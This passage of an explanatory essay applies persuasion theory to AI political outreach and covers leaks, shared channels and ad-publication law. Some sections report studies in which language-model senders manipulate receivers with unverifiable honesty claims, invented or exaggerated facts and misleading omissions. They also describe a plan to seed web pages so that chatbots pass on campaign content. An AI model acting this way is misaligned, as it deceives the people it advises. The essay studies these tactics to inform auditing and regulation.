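| Private channel | Yes, unless the voter shares it | Yes, unless the buyer shares it | Private answers, public web sources |
| Fixed and known rule | Fixed until someone edits it, but not known | The same | Not known, but anyone can test it |
| Coordination across people | Possible | Possible, but often of no use | Difficult for outsiders |
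| Bayesian receivers | Doubtful | Doubtful for people, less so for software | Doubtful |
| No false statements | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

### What can the sender learn, and whom can he reach?

According to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, AI tools let companies find out cheaply and fairly quickly what matters to people and write to them about it. Texting agents can do the same by asking. If a voter texts that she cares about police reform, the campaign learns which facts to discuss, but not her threshold, which is how sure she must be of the candidate before she votes for him. Knowing her concerns is enough for selective disclosure, such as the ski resort's choice of what to advertise, but the best voting schemes also require knowing her threshold.

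An agent could look for a voter's threshold by offering her weak evidence first and adding more until she agrees. This would work only if she didn't notice. If she did, she would hold out for better evidence, just as the more easily persuaded of the two buyers pretended to be wary.

The agents also have long conversations with few of the people they text. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another supplier, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. That is 0.5–2% of everyone texted. The scheme that wins a large electorate has to mislead just over half of the voters at once. Texting alone could not do that, though it might still decide a close race.

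### Is there a rule that people know?

Commitment requires the sender to fix a rule, follow it and make it known. An AI system can follow a rule more predictably than a human canvasser, because each possible reply to a given conversation has a definite probability as long as the system's model, instructions and settings stay the same. But the campaign can rewrite the instructions overnight, and voters never see them. Visigent's plan would have depended on constant revision, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed rule.

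Disclosure laws give voters little of the information the model assumes they have. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant, according to NPR. But a voter who is told this still doesn't know what the assistant would have said if the facts had been different, which she needs to know to apply Bayes' rule.

The theory also leaves out a reason campaigns may have to hide their aims. In the model, the judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction and doesn't hold it against him. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the US and the UK to judge descriptions of campaign outreach, which varied in whether it aimed to inform or persuade and whether a person or a chatbot would conduct it. People found openly persuasive outreach less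 acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Using a chatbot had similar effects, but it did not clearly reduce people's willingness to take part. Nobody in the experiment received an actual campaign message.

A general chatbot's rule is easier to learn than a texting agent's. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question many times, from different accounts, and estimate how often each answer appears. Outsiders have much less access to a texting agent that writes only to chosen voters.

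Coordinating messages across voters is technically simple. The large-electorate scheme needs one random choice, which a campaign could implement by editing the instructions that all its agents share. Neither NPR nor CBS News describes a campaign that does this. Shared instructions also correlate messages by accident, because an error in the approved material can reach every voter who asks about that topic. Coordination has no value for a seller who only wants to sell as many units as possible.

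### Can language models find good signal rules?

Several groups of researchers have made language models play the sender. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turned 475 claims from debate websites and earlier research into persuasion games. One model argued for a claim, and the receiver, usually Llama-3.1-8B, gave its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver by 0.23 points on average, and GPT-4o moved it by 0.06. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 1.27 points and GPT-4o by 0.62.

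The result also depended heavily on the receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. Cheng and You also trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success. The training raised its three-round gain against Llama from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The model also did better against Mistral, which was not used in the training.

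These gains show that the models can persuade other models, but they are weak evidence that the senders found the theory's signal rules. Cheng and You asked each sender to argue for its claim but did not first commit it to a rule that the receiver knew. Larger models varied their messages more from round to round, which the researchers interpret as adaptive disclosure, but they measured how similar the messages were in meaning, not how much each one revealed about the truth. Persuasion also worked best when the receiver's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high, whereas the theory predicts the largest gains for intermediate beliefs.

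Some of the gains are larger than the theory allows. If the receiver knew the sender's rule, its average estimate would not move, so any average gain would have to come from rounding. Suppose the receiver always picks the position nearest to its average estimate on the seven-point scale. Rounding can then shift its answer by at most half a point before the conversation and half a point after, so the average gain could be at most 1 point. Gains of 1.27 and 1.48 points suggest that the receivers did not account for the sender arguing for the claim regardless.

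In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to build the missing rule into the conversation. Their sender states how honest it is. For example, it tells a car buyer to assume that it lies about a bad car 80% of the time, then explains why accepting is still the buyer's best choice. The table shows GPT-5's success rate across 100 scenarios, averaged over five receiver models.

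| GPT-5's method | Given the prior and payoffs | Had to infer them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conversation | 63% | 83% |
| Rhetorical appeals | 61% | 77% |
| Stated odds, with calculations | 98% | 93% |
| Stated odds, in everyday language | 86% | 96% |

Stating the odds helped whether or not GPT-5 was given the prior and payoffs, but it helped less when GPT-5 had to work them out itself, as a real sender would. When given the prior and payoffs, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, succeeded 51% of the time with the calculations and 55% with simple conversation. After training on successful conversations by a larger model, it succeeded 95% of the time.

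However, a seller can describe a rule without committing to it. A seller who lies about every bad car can still claim to lie about only 80% of them. The buyer has no more reason to believe this figure than to believe that the car is good, so the claim is cheap talk. The high success rates show that the receiver models often believed such claims.

Senders can also learn to exploit the ways people depart from Bayes' rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A prosecution tried to persuade a court, and language models played courts that made different reasoning errors. Small models trained to persuade this mix of courts moved beliefs 2.5% to 12% further than those trained only against Bayesian courts, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini.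 Without special instructions, large models updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires, while small ones were less consistent. A buyer's software could therefore match the theory's receiver more closely than the buyer does.

### Do models stay truthful when their interests conflict with the receiver's?

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play a biased adviser. The adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message that nobody can verify. The listener wants to choose exactly that number, while the adviser wants the listener to choose a number that is higher by a known amount.

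With a bias of 0.12, a rational adviser can credibly convey only whether the number is below or above 0.26. The listener then chooses the middle of that range, 0.13 or 0.63. If the true number is exactly 0.26, the adviser would like the listener to choose 0.38, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between them. Below 0.26 it prefers the lower choice and above 0.26 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

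The models usually added the bias to the true number instead and reported the result. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they reported 0.62 when the number was 0.50. At this bias, their messages scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything), while the most informative credible messages score 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

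A listener who knows the adviser's bias subtracts 0.12 from the exaggerated report and learns the truth, but one who takes the report at face value chooses 0.62, the adviser's preferred choice.

The models are open even though some of them can write more strategic messages. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges a rational adviser would use, the newer reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The older models did so in at most 0.5%. A campaign that wanted more strategic messages might get them by including this kind of information in its prompts to a newer model.

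In practice, a receiver can often check some claims but not others. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) models this with a game called MixTalk, played by five language models in three settings: job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. Each claim the sender makes reduces its payoff, and the receiver has a limited budget for checking claims. The sender is penalized if a perfectly reliable check contradicts a claim.

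As claims became easier or harder to check, the senders shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out. In one example, a sender filing an insurance claim reports a genuine lab test but omits the patient's risk factors to make the symptoms look more serious. The receiver notices the omission but misreads it and judges the claim too favourably. Checking facts does not protect a receiver from this kind of mistake.

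Models that were good senders were often weaker receivers. Mahmud and colleagues improved the receivers by giving them written advice drawn from the best play in earlier rounds. If a shopper relies on an AI assistant, her protection may therefore depend on both whose interests it serves and how well it handles sellers' claims.

### What if people make mistakes in updating?

People do not always update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) studies receivers who make systematic errors. In many standard cases, the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior, so the sender can work out which correct posterior will produce the belief he wants and design his signal accordingly.

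The table applies this idea to the prosecutor. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3 and the judge's threshold 0.5, but each judge makes a different error:

- The *cautious* judge moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior.
- The *overreacting* judge counts each piece of evidence twice.
- The *biased* judge gives 20% of the weight to certain guilt and 80% to the correct posterior.

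In each case, the prosecutor chooses the investigation that wins the most convictions.

| Judge | Convictions per 100 defendants | Right verdicts | Average estimated probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 60 | 70 | 30% |
| Cautious | 43 | 87 | 30% |
| Overreacting | 76 | 54 | 38% |
| Biased towards guilt | 80 | 50 | 44% |

The cautious judge benefits from her error because she convicts only when the correct probability of guilt is at least 70%, so the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. de Clippel and Zhang similarly find that a customer can do better on average if she is biased against a product. They also prove that, for a large class of errors, no way of updating is always better or always worse for the sender than Bayes' rule. People's mistakes therefore do not necessarily make AI persuasion more dangerous than the theory predicts.

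Receivers' mistakes in updating their beliefs can also change which kind of message works best. A sender loses nothing by sending only recommendations to Bayesian receivers. De Clippel and Zhang show that this may not hold for receivers who make mistakes when there are more than two states, because messages that are persuasive separately can become unpersuasive when combined into one recommendation. A sender may then do better with varied, detailed messages, which language models produce easily.

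*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that a sender never gains by revealing information in steps rather than all at once to a Bayesian receiver, but often does with a biased one. This might be one reason Cheng and You's models gained more over three rounds than from one message, although three rounds also let them make more arguments.

Wording can matter even when it carries no information. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) model an advertiser whose slogan changes what a customer believes before she sees any evidence, in *Information Design with Large Language Models*. Suppose 30% of products are good, a slogan makes a buyer believe 40% are, and she buys only if she thinks a product is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller can then recommend every good product and two thirds of the bad ones, up from 3/7 of the bad ones without the slogan. The share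 of products he sells rises from 60% to 77%. The buyer thinks a recommended product has a 50% chance of being good, but the true chance is 39%.

The seller has to judge the slogan's effect accurately. If it raises the buyer's belief that the product is good only to 39% and he still recommends two thirds of the bad products, her posterior after a recommendation is just under 49% and she buys nothing. Dütting and colleagues show that small errors can have such large effects when the signal rule is already fixed, but not when the sender can choose the best rule for each slogan.

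### What if people mistake one source for several?

*Correlation neglect* means treating related pieces of information as if they were independent. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studies a receiver who knows how accurate each message is on its own but does not realise that the sender has coordinated them. The coordinated messages all go to the same person, unlike those in the voting schemes.

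Repetition is the simplest way to exploit a receiver who mistakes copies of the same evidence for independent evidence. Suppose the prosecutor sends the judge the result of one investigation in several reports, and she believes they are independent. With two reports, he can win convictions in 76% of cases, up from 60% with one. Five reports raise this to 89% and ten to 94%. However many reports he sends, the judge thinks a defendant she convicts is 50% likely to be guilty, but with ten reports the true figure is only 32%.

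Visigent's plan could create this problem for voters. If a chatbot cites five pages in support of a candidate, a voter may count them as five independent sources even if one firm wrote or paid for them all.

More complex coordination can make people believe the opposite of the truth. In an example from Levy and colleagues, states A and B are equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to be at least two thirds sure of the wrong one. With a single message, he succeeds a third of the time. With ten messages, he can succeed two thirds of the time:

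1. Each message is right 60% of the time, and the receiver knows this.
2. If the state is A, all ten messages point to A a third of the time.
3. The rest of the time, only four point to A and six point to B.
4. Each message is still right with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, so she has no reason to doubt any single one.
5. When she sees six messages for B and four for A, she treats them as independent and thinks B is 69% likely.
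6. If the state is B, the sender does the reverse.

If the receiver knew how the sender had coordinated the messages, she could always work out the truth from the ten messages, because a six-to-four split always favours the wrong state. If she doesn't know, the sender's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of messages grows. Levy and colleagues call this a worst case because it assumes full commitment, many messages and a receiver who suspects nothing.

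Competition between campaigns does not necessarily protect voters from manipulation. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, find that campaigns can manipulate voters who have correlation neglect, even when they understand each campaign separately. When the campaigns target different groups, competition can make extreme voters more polarised.

### What if the sender supplies the interpretation?

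A sender can also change how people interpret facts that he does not control. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), persuaders offer people ways to interpret data they already have. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a sender who provides several interpretations in advance, without knowing what the receiver will see. The receiver then adopts whichever one best explains what she observes.

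Aina's main example is a politician who wants a voter to regard him as the legitimate winner whatever the official result. Before the election, he tells her both that the system is fair and that his opponents may have rigged it. Suppose, for example, that she starts out 60% sure that he will be the legitimate winner.

| Story | If he is the legitimate winner | If he is not | Overall chance of an official win |
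|---|---|---|---|
| Fair election | Official win 90% of the time | Official win 10% of the time | 58% |
| Rigged election | Official win 10% of the time | Official win 50% of the time | 26% |

If officials declare him the winner, the fair story explains the result better, and her belief rises to 93%. If they declare that he lost, the rigged story explains it better, and her belief rises to 73%. Both posteriors are above her prior of 60%, so they cannot average to it.

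Aina finds that the sender's power is limited, because the better a story explains an observation, the less it can move the receiver's belief away from her prior when she sees that observation. His power is greatest when she is undecided. With two states and two possible observations, he can lead a receiver with a 50–50 prior to any belief, whichever observation she sees. The model assumes a naive receiver who does not ask why the sender gave her two conflicting stories.

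A conversational AI could ask a person what she has seen and give her only the interpretation that fits. Other people might get the opposite interpretation, and she would never notice the contradiction. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements about events could miss this, because the facts would be the same in every conversation.

### How useful is the theory, then?

The strongest objection to the theory as a description of AI messages today is that people do not know the signal rule. Bayesian persuasion steers people without giving them false beliefs about their chances. If a recommendation makes a voter 50% sure that a proposal is good, then half of the proposals recommended to her are good. But her beliefs can be false if she is wrong about the rule, like those of a judge who trusts the announced odds while the prosecutor falsifies results. Suppose 30% of proposals are good,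 and the voter trusts an agent to reject four in seven of the bad ones. By recommending every proposal, the agent could raise her average belief that a proposal is good from 30% to 50%, even if every fact it gave her was true.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is a better model than Bayesian persuasion, because AI advisers speak after seeing the relevant information and cannot commit to a rule that outsiders can verify. Cheap talk describes the sender's position well, but it does not explain how people respond. A campaign wants votes whatever the truth, so rational voters should learn nothing from claims they cannot check, but people in experiments change their minds anyway.

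A texting agent that works from approved material is closer to selective disclosure, which requires facts that voters can trust but no commitment. The voters are probably more like the unwary consumers described earlier than the wary ones, since few of them know what else is in the approved material. Selective disclosure fits less well when the agent goes beyond that material or misstates it.

The theory is more useful as a benchmark. It gives the most an assistant could achieve if it told no lies and people understood its rule. For example, if 30% of products are good and buyers need to be at least 50% sure that a product is good, the assistant can make a sale at most 60% of the time. Persistently higher sales would mean that an assumption had failed, perhaps because the assistant lied, or because buyers misunderstood its rule or updated their beliefs incorrectly. Lower sales would not prove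 that the assumptions held, since cautious buyers can keep sales below 60% even when the assistant is dishonest.

To use the benchmark, an auditor would need to know how often the products are good, how sure buyers need to be before they buy, and what the assistant recommends when a product is good and when it is bad. Companies and campaigns usually don't publish all of this information. The audit is feasible for a product with a known failure rate, but a candidate's promises are much harder to assess because there may be no agreed probability that the candidate will keep them.

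## What happens if people compare their messages, or all messages must be published?

Besides an outside auditor, recipients can also act as a check on a private sender by comparing their messages. Sometimes a single shared message is enough to ruin the sender's plan.

### One leaked message

*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* uses the three buyers described earlier, with persuasion levels of 1, 0.5 and 0.001, to show what a leak can do. The seller earns 1 per unit sold and pays a total of 0.5√*n* to produce *n* units. His profit is therefore 0.50 from one sale, 1.29 from two and 2.13 from three. His best private scheme tells everyone "yes" about a good product and treats a bad one like this:

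| Who hears "yes" | Probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First buyer only | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| First and second buyers | 0.499 | 1.29 |
| All three buyers | 0.001 | 2.13 |

The seller earns about 0.90 on average from a bad product. Suppose the third buyer, who is by far the most sceptical, shows her message to the other two. She gets a "no" for 999 in every 1,000 bad products and a "yes" for every good one. When the others see a "no", they know the product is bad and refuse to buy it. The seller's average profit on a bad product falls to about 0.002.

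He can protect himself by adding noise, so that a "no" no longer proves anything:

- If the product is good, he tosses a coin for each buyer separately and tells her "yes" only if it lands heads.
- If it is bad, he uses the old scheme a quarter of the time and otherwise tells nobody "yes".

Suppose the second buyer hears "yes" and sees the third buyer's "no". This happens with a quarter of good products and about an eighth of bad ones. She still buys, because the second figure is half the first, the most her persuasion level of 0.5 allows. The seller now earns a quarter of 0.90, or about 0.22, on a bad product, whichever buyer leaks.

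But the noise cuts his average profit on a good product from 2.13 to 0.94, because half of the messages about good products now read "no". With these numbers, he does better by giving up on the third buyer and making a public announcement to the other two. If he recommends every good product and half of the bad ones, he earns 1.29 on a good product and 0.65 on a bad one, and leaks don't matter because the announcement is already public.

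Noise is more useful in large groups of very different buyers. The paper describes buyers with persuasion levels of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, where each additional buyer is worth twice as much as the one before if everyone easier to persuade also buys. The profit from private messages grows in proportion to the number of buyers, while the profit from a public message never exceeds a fixed amount. With many buyers, a seller who keeps only a quarter of the private profit can still earn far more than with a public message.

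### How the loss grows with more leaks

If each buyer may see up to *k* leaked messages, the coin-toss method guarantees the seller 1/2^(*k*+1) of his original profit on bad products. That is a quarter with one leak, an eighth with two and less than 0.05% with ten. The paper proves that no scheme does substantially better in the worst cases. With *n* buyers, about log₂ *n* leaks per buyer, or about ten for a thousand buyers, can be enough to make private persuasion worth at most a constant factor more than public persuasion.

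A sender with diminishing returns loses less. He can tell each buyer "yes" only about one time in *k*, because losing some buyers at random barely reduces his profit. The loss then grows in proportion to *k* instead of doubling with each leak. With ten leaks, this method guarantees him about 3.5% of his original profit on bad products.

These guarantees hold even for the most damaging leaks, and random leaks do less harm. In the three-buyer example, if one buyer chosen at random shows the others her message, the seller still earns about 0.52 on a bad product with the original scheme. He can raise this to about 0.81 by always telling the third buyer "no", so that her message reveals nothing. He loses her as a customer, but she almost never bought bad products anyway.

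A screenshot posted on social media is also a bigger threat to the sender than the same screenshot sent to a friend. When the sender's gains grow with each extra buyer and *k* random people show their messages to one other person, he can keep a fixed share of his profit however large *k* is. If they post the messages for everyone, the paper proves only that he can keep a share that shrinks in proportion to *k*.

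### Channels that some people share

Many messages fall between fully private and fully public. For example, two neighbours may watch the same television channel but read different newspapers. Babichenko and colleagues study when such overlaps limit the sender. They prove that he can achieve everything he could with private channels unless one receiver sees every channel that another sees. In that case, the first receiver always knows at least as much as the second, so the sender cannot tell the second anything privately.

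The proof borrows a method from cryptography called secret sharing. Suppose there are three channels. Ann sees channels 1 and 2, Ben sees 2 and 3, and Carol sees 1 and 3. The sender can give Ann a private "yes" or "no" like this:

1. He tosses a coin and broadcasts the result on channel 1.
2. On channel 2 he broadcasts the same result if he means "yes" and the opposite if he means "no".
3. Ann compares the two and reads the message.
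4. Ben sees only channel 2 and Carol only channel 1, and each sees what looks like a random coin toss.

He can send Ben and Carol private messages the same way, with new coin tosses. Even a large population needs few channels, as long as each person sees a different half of them. By Babichenko and colleagues' formula, four channels are enough for six people, and 23 for a million.

This result shows what is possible, but real audiences don't decode advertisements by comparing a television channel with a newspaper. Software that reads messages for people could easily do so. For human audiences, the more useful lesson is that some overlap between audiences does not by itself make persuasion public.

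### Voters who talk to one another

When people show each other their messages, the sender can lose the advantage of tailoring them. *Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) describes a chief executive who wants a three-member board to approve a new hire. The candidate is good with probability 1/3, each member votes yes if they think that probability is at least 1/2, and two votes are enough. With private reports, the board approves the hire 5/6 of the time. If two of the members show each other their reports, this falls to 2/3, the same as with a public report. Those two members now have the same information and vote the same way, and the third member can't approve the hire alone, so the chief executive has to convince both.

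More conversation does not always reduce manipulation. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion*, return to the software company that needs five of nine clients, with a prior of 1/3. The table shows the company's best chance of success under different ways of sharing reports among clients. The figure for the hub comes from a formula in the 2022 paper.

| Who shares reports | Chance of success |
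|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.3% |
| Four separate pairs | 88.9% |
| Each client with two neighbours, in a circle | 93.3% |
| Everyone with one central client | 86.7% |
| Everyone with everyone | 66.7% |

The company does better with the circle than with the pairs, even though the circle has nine links and the pairs have only four. When the software is bad and the company runs its misleading campaign, it tells two neighbouring clients "no" and the other seven "yes". The clients on either side of those two see a "no" and work out the truth. That leaves five who see only "yes", exactly the number the company needs. With pairs, the company can't divide the clients as precisely, because both members of a pair always make the same choice.

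The central client sees every report, so the company would lose more than it gained by persuading her. It does best to ignore her and try to persuade the other eight.

Adding a single friendship can even help the sender. In another example from the 2022 paper, the sender needs four of eight votes to win. Five voters form a group in which two well-connected members see all the group's messages, and the other three voters are outside it. The sender wins at most 5/6 of the time. If one of the less connected members becomes friends with an outsider, the sender can win every time. She now sees the outsider's message, which the two well-connected members do not, so they no longer know everything she knows, and the sender can again choose exactly which four people to mislead.

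Kerman and Tenev conclude that encouraging voters to talk may not improve collective decisions. But in their model, the sender knows exactly who talks to whom and adapts the scheme accordingly. If the software company did not know about the four pairs and kept its original scheme, its chance of success would fall from 93.3% to about 36%, barely above the 33.3% it would get by telling the truth. The model also assumes that people show their friends only their own messages. If they also forwarded what others had shown them, everyone in a connected group would end up with the same information.

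Telling friends how an AI advised you to vote can limit its influence as much as sending them the whole conversation. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, study "semi-private" persuasion, in which everyone sees what the sender recommends to everyone else, but any further information stays private. In the earlier three-voter example, a voter who learned that another had received a "no" would know that the proposal was bad, whatever her own message was. The sender's chance of winning would therefore drop from 75% to 60%, the same as with a public signal.

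### Would publishing every advertisement work?

Comparing messages with friends is haphazard, but publishing all campaign advertisements, as Titova proposes, would let every voter compare them. Left and right voters would then share one belief about the challenger's policy, and no single belief can win over both groups. Voters may still be unsure of his policy, and their shared belief may be inaccurate, but he could no longer gain by leading each group to a different belief.

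Voters can use published messages only if they are published before the vote. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* notes that 1,433 targeted advertisements from the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum eventually became public, but Facebook didn't give them to a parliamentary committee until July 2018, two years after the vote.

Even if messages are published in time, a sender keeps the power he has with a public signal. In the earlier example with a left-wing majority, the challenger wins 52% of the time with a public message, compared with 30% if voters knew his exact policy. The difference is the 22% of cases in which a published and entirely true message leads voters to elect a challenger they would reject if they knew his exact policy.

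Publication may also have a smaller effect if the challenger does not know which group will decide the election. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* describes a public "divide-and-conquer" strategy for this case. Suppose left voters' ideal policy is −0.2, right voters' is 0.4, and each side is equally likely to have a majority. If the challenger's policy is between −0.6 and 0, he publicly says so, and if it is to the right of 0, he says that instead. Left voters accept the first message and right voters accept the second, so he wins 40% of the time. He would win 30% of the time if he revealed his exact policy and about 51% with private messages, so publication removes only part of his advantage.

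### What the law requires

In *Fool Me Once*, Wood and Ravel (2018) proposed that US campaign finance regulators require platforms to store and publish political advertisements, along with the audience for each one. They argue that government must not regulate the content of political speech but can require transparency about it. Publishing the audience lets opponents reply to the people who saw an advertisement, for example to correct a misleading claim. Titova's model leaves out this purpose.

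The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements they show, including who paid for each one, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Who Targets Me, a group that works to make online political advertising more transparent, argues that the act could have gone further. The group also wants archives to include transcripts of video and audio, because the files are slow to process and researchers cannot review them all.

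A second law, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, covers political advertising and has applied since October 2025. Publishers must label political advertisements and state who paid for them, which vote they concern and whether they were targeted. Online, a campaign may use personal data for targeting only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. The campaign may not use sensitive data, which includes political opinions, for profiling at all.

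The ban on profiling directly affects Titova's challenger, because he has to know which voters are on the left and which are on the right. But he could still send different leaflets to left-wing and right-wing districts, because the ban covers only online advertising that uses personal data.

Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU. This closed two of the main routes for targeted advertisements, but it also left much less to record in their archives. Campaigns can still reach voters through ordinary posts, text messages and chatbots.

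### Do AI conversations count as advertising?

The EU regulation defines political advertising broadly enough to cover some AI conversations. It includes messages spread "by any means" on behalf of a party or candidate, whether the campaign pays someone else to send them or does so itself. Its definition of targeting includes addressing a message to one specific person. How it applies depends on who is behind the conversation:

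- **A campaign's own agent** appears to be covered, because the campaign is using it to win votes. The consent rules would then apply if the agent used personal data to decide what to tell each voter.
- **A paid political message inside a chatbot's answer** would also appear to count, like a paid message anywhere else.
- **A general chatbot answering a voter's question** probably falls outside the definition if nobody has paid for the answer and its maker is not trying to influence the vote.
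- **Web pages written to influence chatbots**, as in Visigent's plan for the Minogue campaign, are harder to classify. The pages may be political advertising, but a chatbot that paraphrases them may pass on their content without any label.

Even where the definition fits, the transparency rules fit less well because they were written mainly for companies that publish finished advertisements for clients. An agent writes each reply during the conversation, so there is no finished advertisement to label and archive in advance. The platform archives under the Digital Services Act would not capture a text conversation between a campaign and a voter either. The California and North Dakota laws mentioned earlier require campaigns to disclose that a virtual assistant is writing, but not to publish what it writes.

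### Objections to publication

Few people read archives, and how much this matters depends on how close the election is. In Titova's example, 40% of voters are on the left with an ideal policy of −0.2, 20% prefer the status quo of 0, and 40% are on the right with an ideal of 0.4. When the challenger wins, he has given left and right voters different ranges for his policy. Left voters who look up the right's message learn nothing new, because its range contains all of theirs. Right voters who look up the left's message learn that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and reject him. He would otherwise get 80% of the vote, so he still wins unless at least three quarters of right voters look it up. If the split were 26%, 48% and 26%, he would otherwise get only 52%, and he would not win if one right voter in thirteen looked it up.

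Voters don't have to read the archive, since journalists and opponents can do it for them. Opponents have a strong reason to look for contradictions between messages, and with a published list of audiences, they would know where to send their reply. But someone still has to reach those voters before election day, and the voters have to believe a correction from a rival.

**Conversations are private.** Publishing a conversation, unlike publishing an advertisement, would also reveal what the voter wrote, which may include her political opinions or details about her health or her family's finances. Wood and Ravel argue that platforms can publish audiences while protecting privacy. That is plausible for an audience such as "women over 50 in Ohio", but protecting privacy is much harder when the audience is one person and the message answers something she said.

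If an agent works from approved material, the campaign could avoid most of this problem by publishing that material and the instructions on which voters should hear which parts. Left and right voters could then see the same facts without anyone's conversation becoming public. This would miss anything the agent made up. Auditors could look for that by posing as different kinds of voters and publishing the replies, as long as the agent treated them like real voters.

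**Publication may discourage speech.** Voters may ask fewer questions if they think a stranger could read them. Small campaigns may stop advertising if the paperwork costs more than the advertisements are worth. A transparency law can reduce lawful political speech without banning any of it. When Google and Meta withdrew from political advertising in response to such a law, honest advertisements disappeared along with misleading ones. A newcomer who relies on paid advertising to become known may lose more from this than a well-known incumbent.

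The rules can limit this burden by applying only to campaigns and paid persuasion above a certain size, which would exempt private citizens and small groups. But a threshold based on spending would work less well for AI than for television, because an agent that holds thousands of conversations may cost very little to run. A threshold based on the number of people contacted would be harder to avoid.
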